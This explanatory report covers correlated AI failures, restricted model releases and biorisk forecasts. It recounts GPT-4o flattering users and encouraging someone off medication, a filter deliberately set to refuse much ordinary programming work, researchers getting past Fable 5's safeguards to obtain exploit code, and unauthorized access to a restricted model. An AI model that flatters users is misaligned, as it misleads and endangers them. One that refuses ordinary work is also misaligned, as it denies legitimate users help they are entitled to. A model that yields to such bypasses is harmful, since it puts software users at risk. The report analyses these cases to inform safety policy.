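The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3 when the advisers are independent (*ρ* = 0) and about 100 when they share one fault (*ρ* = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 3 to about 32, so even a modest tendency to make the same mistakes makes the total much less predictable.

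Ruining 1,000 people at once every century can be much worse than ruining ten every year, because the 1,000 may all need the same hospital, insurer or court at the same time. If the damage only adds up, the two are equal on average. Shared faults are also hard to predict from experience, because a model that has one may look flawless until it fails. On the other hand, a problem that affects a thousand people is easier to notice than different problems affecting ten, and a developer that hosts its model can fix the fault for everyone at once.

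### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to make such a repair in April 2025, just after it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about half a billion weekly users. The new version flattered people, praising poor business plans and, in one widely shared conversation, encouraging a person who claimed to have stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought this signal had weakened the part of its training that kept flattery in check. Training on many individually reasonable thumbs-up ratings made the model worse.

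The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, and restoring the old version took about a day.

Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have recalled. If the flattering GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, anyone who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using the model.

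A developer that hosts its model can correct mistakes quickly, but its mistakes also reach users quickly. Open weights would probably have slowed both the faulty update and its repair. People who download models decide when to upgrade, so the update would not have reached hundreds of millions of them within days.

The developer must also be willing to use its control. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the old model, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers.

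### Better work that is more alike

A model can behave as its developer intended and still make its users' work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could get one idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no help. Other people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI.

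In one experiment, stories by writers who could get five ideas from an AI scored about 8% higher for novelty than stories by writers without AI, and the least creative writers gained the most. But stories by writers who could get one idea from the AI were about 11% more similar to one another than stories written without it. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it made the stories less varied as a group.

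The loss of variety can be larger for ideas than for prose. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which people came up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with all of the comparison group's. Nine people using ChatGPT gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Requiring everyone to use the same two items may have exaggerated the effect, but the ideas of people using ChatGPT were also less varied in most of the other comparisons.

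How much an AI makes people's writing alike depends on how developers train it and how people use it. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 people write essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's preferences. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with the original GPT-3. The sentences the writers contributed themselves stayed just as varied. This suggests developers could restore some variety, although a less predictable model might also be less helpful.

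At least one large experiment found the opposite effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people earlier participants' ideas, sometimes mixed with AI's, before asking for their own. When many of the examples came from AI, people's ideas became more varied, though no more creative on average. The participants did not consult a chatbot. Adding AI's suggestions to human ones may therefore increase variety, even though relying on AI for the first draft tends to reduce it.

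Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million scientific papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower, and scientists who followed up the same work engaged with each other 22% less.

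This study was observational, and ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots. These methods need a lot of data, so they draw researchers towards topics where data already exist. The cause therefore differs from the one in the writing experiments, but scientists, like the writers, have a personal reason to do something that narrows the field.

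Variety matters most when success is rare, so even a narrowing of 4.6% could matter, though it may be worth accepting in exchange for more discoveries. If 100 researchers each pursue a different idea with a 1% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, but it falls to 1% if an AI model leads them all to the same idea. Researchers would probably do better to use AI to test their ideas than to choose them.

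### Companionship

AI companions may also have effects that can't be seen in any single conversation. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

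The study doesn't show that AI made them lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both loneliness and chatbot use. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, and 33% had used AI as a companion. If both figures describe the same group, at most 7% lacked such a friendship, so at least 26% had both a close friend and an AI companion. Most of those who used AI as a companion therefore didn't do so because they had nobody else.

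Experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, by about as much as after talking to another person, and that the effect recurred each day for a week. A week is too short to show whether people later spend less time with their friends.

If AI companions replaced time with friends, some of the harm would fall on people other than the user. A teenager who stays in to talk to a chatbot may have a pleasant evening, but a friend who wanted company has one fewer person to call. An experiment that measures only the user's loneliness would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns that adopted AI companions at different times. For now, the effect is only plausible.

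### Whether fewer providers would make this worse

If a few companies supplied everyone's AI, they would have considerable power, and each of their mistakes would reach more people. To see how much the number of providers matters, suppose the 1,000 advice-seekers in the example are divided equally among providers, and each provider's model independently has a 1% chance of a ruinous fault.

| Providers | Chance that at least one has the fault | People each fault affects | Expected number ruined |
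|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 200 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1 | 10 |

Having more providers makes faults more frequent but smaller. This helps when a very large failure is disproportionately bad, and it leaves people with a working alternative when one model fails. But a large provider might afford better testing. If relying on one provider halved the chance of a fault, the expected number ruined would fall from ten to five, though a fault would still ruin all 1,000 at once.

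The table overstates how much competition helps, because it assumes that different companies' models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

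Different AI models can give similar answers even to creative prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Developers train on much of the same text and reward similar kinds of answer, and some train their models on the output of other developers' models, so a new company's model may add little variety.

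Open weights can make shared faults either less or more likely. An organisation can keep running an old version when a bad update affects everyone else, or retrain a model until it behaves quite differently. But if hundreds of products are built on one popular open-weight model, they share its faults even though they have different names, and no single company can repair them all. A hospital that wants a second opinion from another AI model should therefore check whether the two models make the same mistakes, even if they come from different suppliers.

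## Attempts by developers to keep control through restricted access

Developers who worry about a new model sometimes delay its public release or offer it only to people they have approved. Since 2019, some of these restrictions have failed quickly or achieved little, as would be expected if makers lose control soon after release. Others have lasted, and the results differ largely because developers were trying to control different things.

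### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt with GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Two students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI therefore kept the full model's abilities from the public for about six months, and withheld its own version for another ten weeks.

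The delay gave outside researchers time to study GPT-2. A group at Cornell University found that people thought articles by the full version were only marginally more credible than articles by the next largest version. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full version's text. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and no wave of machine-written fake news followed the full release. The delay therefore can't have prevented much harm, and GPT-2 is a poor test of how much harm a delay could prevent with a dangerous model.

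In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers. Within a week, somebody had put them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by mid-March programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. After that, the restriction kept out only people who respected Meta's licence, such as companies that wanted to avoid legal risk. In July Meta gave up this approach and released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

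### Mythos Preview and its first partners

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and also restricted access to the hosted service. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations responsible for important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

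*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to the model on the first day. One of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They were still using the model two weeks later, though not for hacking. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

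David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse supports his claim. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was the ease of this break-in.

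The intruders had access to the service but not to the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out once it found their route. However, a developer can't remove intruders until it notices them, and a hostile group could do a lot in two weeks with a model that finds software flaws.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. The public could now use the model for most purposes, but not for hacking or for most questions about biology and chemistry.

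Anthropic enforces this with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The classifiers also look for distillation attempts, because a rival that copied the model's abilities could release them without the safeguards. Anthropic keeps customers' traffic for 30 days, which lets it look for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

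Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. They found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, so it aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch the people using them.

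The new arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

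Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers made the model identify several software flaws and write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk and the shutdown made nobody safer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details that might have contradicted it.

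The episode shows that a host can withdraw a model completely. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it cut them all off the same day. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the government had in effect withdrawn a technology worldwide by secret letter, although the law is unsettled on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

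### Approved users

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, approved individuals as well as organisations. Security workers could verify their identity online, and companies could apply for whole teams. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, for the users it had vetted most thoroughly. OpenAI hoped to reach thousands of people, while Anthropic had started with about 50 organisations.

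Either way, the developer decides who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that success in the security business used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on whether an AI developer gives a company access. A small security firm without access to Mythos Preview had to compete with CrowdStrike, which had it from the first day. Howard's warning about concentrated power applies here even if the developers choose honestly, because nobody elected them and a firm they turn down has no obvious way to appeal.

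Anthropic has since given many more users access. It extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In the summer it began adding the model to security tools that defenders already use, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. Since 6 October, qualifying security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic is moving the original Glasswing members into one of these levels. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2, which matters to a hospital with a small security budget.

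Each time a developer extends access to more people, the group with access becomes more useful to defenders and harder to police. Vetting can establish who applicants are and where they work, but not what they or their colleagues will do later. It also does not stop thieves from stealing or reselling accounts.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai intended from the start to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, so it could control only the timing of their release. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold them back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime. The company was worried about the model's ability to find flaws, which it had deliberately developed by training the model on hacking tasks.

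OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated, citing the British and American tests of Kimi K3. But K3 was a different model, and Epoch AI's later work with Firefox partly supports Brockman's warning.

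Mozilla learned about the flaw behind all six attacks only in the autumn, long after the two weeks of private testing had ended. Z.ai's partners had either missed it or never looked for it. Two weeks is enough time to check some important programs and warn their makers, but people who download a model can spend years using it to search for flaws.

### What the delays bought

| Model | What the developer withheld | Who could have it | How long | What ended the restriction |
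|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The larger versions | OpenAI and a few research partners | Almost 9 months | OpenAI's decision, after others had built a copy |
| LLaMA | The weights | Approved researchers | About a week | A leak |
| Mythos Preview | The whole model | About 50 organisations at first | 9 weeks | A successor with stronger safeguards |
| Mythos 5 and later versions | Help with hacking and biology | Approved organisations | Since June 2026 | Still in force, for a growing group |
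| GLM-5.3 | The weights | Selected security partners | 2 weeks | Publication, as planned |

Only Anthropic has published much evidence about what defenders did with the time. According to its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

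Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws in them that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

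The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something was "fishy" about the data, that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's tests contradict that denial, at least for hacking in general, but he was right that outsiders could check little.

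They had more by September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through Anthropic's published list of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 26,153 |
| Entered in the public list | 2,736 |
| Reported to maintainers but not yet fixed | 2,096 |
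| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed, according to the list | 202 |
| Fixed, according to Anthropic's own dashboard | 421 |

Garrity emphasises that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings. That figure is a little unfair, because most of the 26,153 findings were unchecked and many were minor. Maintainers had fixed about 8% of the findings that had reached them, or twice that share if the dashboard is right. The list also leaves out repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

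At 202 fixes in five months, maintainers would need more than four years to deal with the 2,096 reports still open. Using the dashboard's figure, they would need about two years. Maintainers had received many of the reports only recently, so the pace may well rise, but both estimates are far longer than any lead Anthropic can expect to keep.

Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, did better. Companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own programs in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies could change their code at once, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. The number of flaws fixed seems to depend at least as much on who does the repairs as on which model finds the flaws.

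OpenAI, another closed developer, caught up with Anthropic in the same month that Mythos Preview appeared, when it released GPT-5.5, the other model in which AISI saw a large jump in hacking ability. Anthropic's lead over open-weight models lasted longer. In July, three months later, Kimi K3 still fell well short of the strongest American models on the simulated company network. The restriction therefore gave defenders at least a few months before anyone could run a comparable model without safeguards, though rival developers' decisions to keep their own models closed mattered just as much.

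The filters also hindered some defenders by refusing their requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and the version it added after the June shutdown flags even more ordinary programming work. Such refusals are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter stops 99% of attackers' requests and 5% of everybody else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 99 from attackers and 4,995 from other people, about 50 times as many. A refusal from Fable 5 is fairly mild, because a weaker model answers instead, but refusals were a serious obstacle for Hugging Face's staff, who met them during a break-in. Approval programmes help such people only if they have applied before the emergency.

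### Using the interval

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that nobody can confine an AI ability to a few trusted people for long. The cost of building a model at any given level falls quickly, so a government that wanted to stop the spread would have to police more and more people, and eventually their home computers. But the first developers to reach a dangerous ability get there well before most others can. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She wants governments and companies to treat the first appearance of an ability as a warning, and to use the interval to prepare for almost anyone having it.

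On this view, a restriction that ends has failed only if defenders did nothing while it lasted. LLaMA's restriction gave defenders almost no time. Project Glasswing gave them some, and its partners used it, but open-source projects ran short of people to make repairs, as curl had. Anthropic originally offered up to $100 million in credits for its own model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but maintainers who were asking for fewer reports might have preferred a different split between credits and donations.

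Toner's approach is less useful where defences take years to build, as vaccines do. In those cases, a developer has a stronger reason to withhold an ability for as long as it can.

Other researchers want formal rules about who may have which models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish a model's weights only after showing that they can manage its risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They say the main obstacle is that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

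Toh and Jain propose that regulators, rather than developers, decide who can use a model, through three tiers of access. Anyone could use small teaching models anonymously and download their weights. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger models, under conditions that tighten as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through services that log their use. A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide the tier. A tutoring program that could act by itself for long periods would therefore go into the top tier, even though its purpose is educational.

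This would answer the complaint that AI companies have become kingmakers, but it has other problems. An ability that belongs in the top tier today may run on a gaming computer in a year or two, so regulators would have to keep moving models to lower tiers or try to restrict models that are already widely available. They would also need the cooperation of countries whose developers publish the weights of their best models. The June shutdown is an awkward precedent for official control. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear, transparent procedures, which the order of 12 June did not follow.

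### The Pentagon dispute

Developers also try to control what their approved customers do, usually by contract. Anthropic's dispute with the American military shows that this control is weak when the customer is a state.

In 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted that it be able to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic held to its terms in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label keeps a supplier out of military contracts and is usually meant to guard against sabotage and spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

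Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to choose targets without a person, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government is already allowed to buy. The Pentagon replied that elected governments and the law should determine how an army fights, and that a private supplier should not have a veto. People who don't want a few AI companies to run the world might agree with the Pentagon on that point, whatever they think of autonomous weapons.

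The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

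The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, although Anthropic had said in court filings that it couldn't switch Claude off or alter it once the military was running it. The ruling treats developer control, usually an argument for hosted models, as a reason to distrust them. Safety researchers value a developer's power to update or withdraw a model after release, but a general may worry that the supplier could use that power to shut the model off. Governments that share this worry have a reason to prefer models whose weights they hold themselves.

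Anthropic kept the power to refuse, but it could not decide how the American military used AI, because the military had other suppliers and the government could punish the company for refusing.

### Which controls lasted

Developers kept the powers they could exercise alone, on computers that they or their hosts ran. Anthropic replaced a weak classifier within three weeks and withdrew its best model in an evening. It can still close an account when it detects abuse, and OpenAI could still withdraw a bad version of GPT-4o years after ChatGPT's launch. These powers have not weakened over time or as the number of users grew, but they depend on how well the developer monitors use and whether it is willing to act. A developer loses them for any model whose weights get out.

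Keeping an ability exclusive was much harder, because it depended on other people. Every contractor and approved user had to be careful, and every rival had to be slower or equally cautious. LLaMA's restriction failed within a week because of a leak. GPT-2's restriction was still in place when two students built a copy, but it no longer served its purpose. Another closed model rivalled Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, though open-weight developers needed longer.

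Anthropic's attempt to control how the Pentagon used its AI failed for a different reason, because its customer was part of the government and could also make the rules. The Pentagon was an identified customer with a contract, and Anthropic knew exactly which uses it objected to, so wider access was not the cause.

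## Forecasts and surveys of the risk from wider access

Restricting a model is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh the drawbacks. The worst harms, such as an epidemic caused with the help of AI, have not happened, so their likelihood can't be calculated from past cases. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights still needs some idea of how likely such an epidemic is, so researchers have asked experts and experienced forecasters to estimate it.

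Experts know things that the records of past misuse leave out. A virologist has some idea which steps beginners fail at, and someone who studies terrorists knows how few of them have tried to use a disease. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". They say analysts can't assign a probability to a catastrophe they haven't imagined, and propose systematically writing and refining disaster scenarios to accompany the numerical estimates.

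### Why a quiet year proves so little

If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting the wet days. This doesn't work for very rare events. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic is hardly any evidence about who was right, because the first expert gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%. Even if the second expert is right, there is only about a 50% chance of seeing an epidemic within 46 years.

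Researchers can partly address this problem by asking the same people a related question whose answer will be known soon. Accurate answers to that question are some reason to trust the harder forecast, provided both need the same skill.

### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists chosen mainly for doing well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

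The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 abilities that AI might acquire and asked the experts how each would change their estimates. The median rose to 1.5% for the scenario in which AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be 3% at the lower estimate and 14% at the higher one.

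The experts were more hopeful about prevention. They first supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, which raised the median to 1.25%. They then supposed that the most advanced models also had to be closed and have safeguards against jailbreaks, and that companies that make DNA had to check their customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk.

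That estimate is for the two measures together, so it doesn't show how much keeping models closed would help. Screening might provide most of the benefit, since it can stop someone whether they used an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

### Abilities that arrived early

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the hypothetical abilities between 2030 and 2040. But in April 2025, the Institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the top virologists. Later models have beaten expert virologists on the same test by a wide margin. The Institute thought AI had probably also reached a second ability, answering long questions about biological threats well. There is no comparable evidence that half of non-experts can make influenza. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, few novices managed even part of such work.

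Experts who thought AI was years from passing the virology test may have pictured a system that was also much better at everything else an attacker needs. A model that passes the test early may be less capable than that, so the yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now.

A newer survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, supports this. Parry, Williams and colleagues recruited 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had passed the virology test months earlier. The definition was slightly broader this time because $1 trillion of damage also counted, which should have raised the estimate. The two surveys had different participants, and some may not have known about the test result. Still, what people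 say they would believe if something happened seems to be a poor guide to what forecasters believe once it has happened.

The 77 participants also predicted the result of Hong and colleagues' trial before it was known.

| | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual share who completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

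The biosecurity experts came in between. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are uncertain.

Three months later, 65 of the participants learned the result and gave new estimates of the outbreak risk. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The participants also estimated that the risk would roughly double, to 0.7%, if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold rise in the success rate might only double the risk because a capable novice must still want to cause an epidemic, obtain the materials and avoid detection.

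Participants' estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. The estimates also include the risk of accidental laboratory leaks as well as terrorism, because the survey counted such leaks as human-caused.

The median participant expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. This forecast will be much easier to check, and a far higher success rate would be a reason to distrust the participants' low estimates of the outbreak risk.

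### Working backwards from an attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and then work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this exercise to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

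Stephen Casper, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, discussed the study in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expects that there will eventually be a major attack, defined as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He thinks the risk may become credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already.

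Casper thinks the developer of a closed model can make it very secure by combining all the available protections, from filtering training data to monitoring customers, and that it is a mistake to leave some of them out.

Distributors make altered models easy to find. Casper counts 15,000 models on Hugging Face that people have modified to stop them from refusing requests. He thinks governments should try to make catastrophes less likely and also prepare to withstand those that happen.

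Three of the forecasts he gave in the interview differ in how easily anyone could check them.

| Casper's forecast | How to check it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The main danger is a biological, chemical or cyber attack | Identify the method after an attack | The study leaves out attacks with conventional weapons |
| The attacker will probably use an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one | Examine the attacker's computers and the developer's logs | Any closed model that helped a terrorist will look poorly protected afterwards |
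| An open-weight model may match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking by about Christmas 2026 | Give the models the same tests | Results may depend on which tests are used |

The second forecast would be more informative if someone rated the protections on each closed model now, before an attack. The third is the easiest to check. Casper assumes that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, and in October Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months for hacking. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so at that lag an open-weight model would match it between 9 December and 9 January. A match in that period would support Casper's view of how quickly abilities spread, but it wouldn't show that a terrorist attack is close.

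The first major attack may also differ from those in the study. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who said the group had used AI to improve its bombs and tactics, though no known case has reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and that propaganda and recruitment will be among its most important uses. A count of major attacks would miss much of this. If AI helped terrorists kill three more people in each of 20 small attacks, 60 more people would die without any attack passing the threshold of 50.

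Past fears about terrorism suggest that forecasts may also overstate the risk. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recalls that the Bush administration was preoccupied after 9/11 with the idea of terrorists acquiring such weapons. In the years that followed, terrorists only experimented with crude versions that killed few people. Hummel's title still raises the possibility of "a dystopian future", and the earlier forecasters were judging groups that had no AI to help them.

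Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to any precise-looking probability of AI catastrophe. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent their careers studying environmental predictions of doom. They recommend examining the paths to disaster and the assumptions behind each number. A pre-mortem examines such paths, so it may be useful even to someone who distrusts every percentage in the epidemic surveys.

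### What 272 experts feared

In a much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and elsewhere consulted 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks of every kind. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

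The surveys measured different things, so this far more alarming result can't be compared directly with 0.3% a year. The panel's catastrophes included a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A severe cyberattack could conceivably cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

The panel's probabilities also can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. A single attack might count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but the chance implied by the panel's answers could be much lower.

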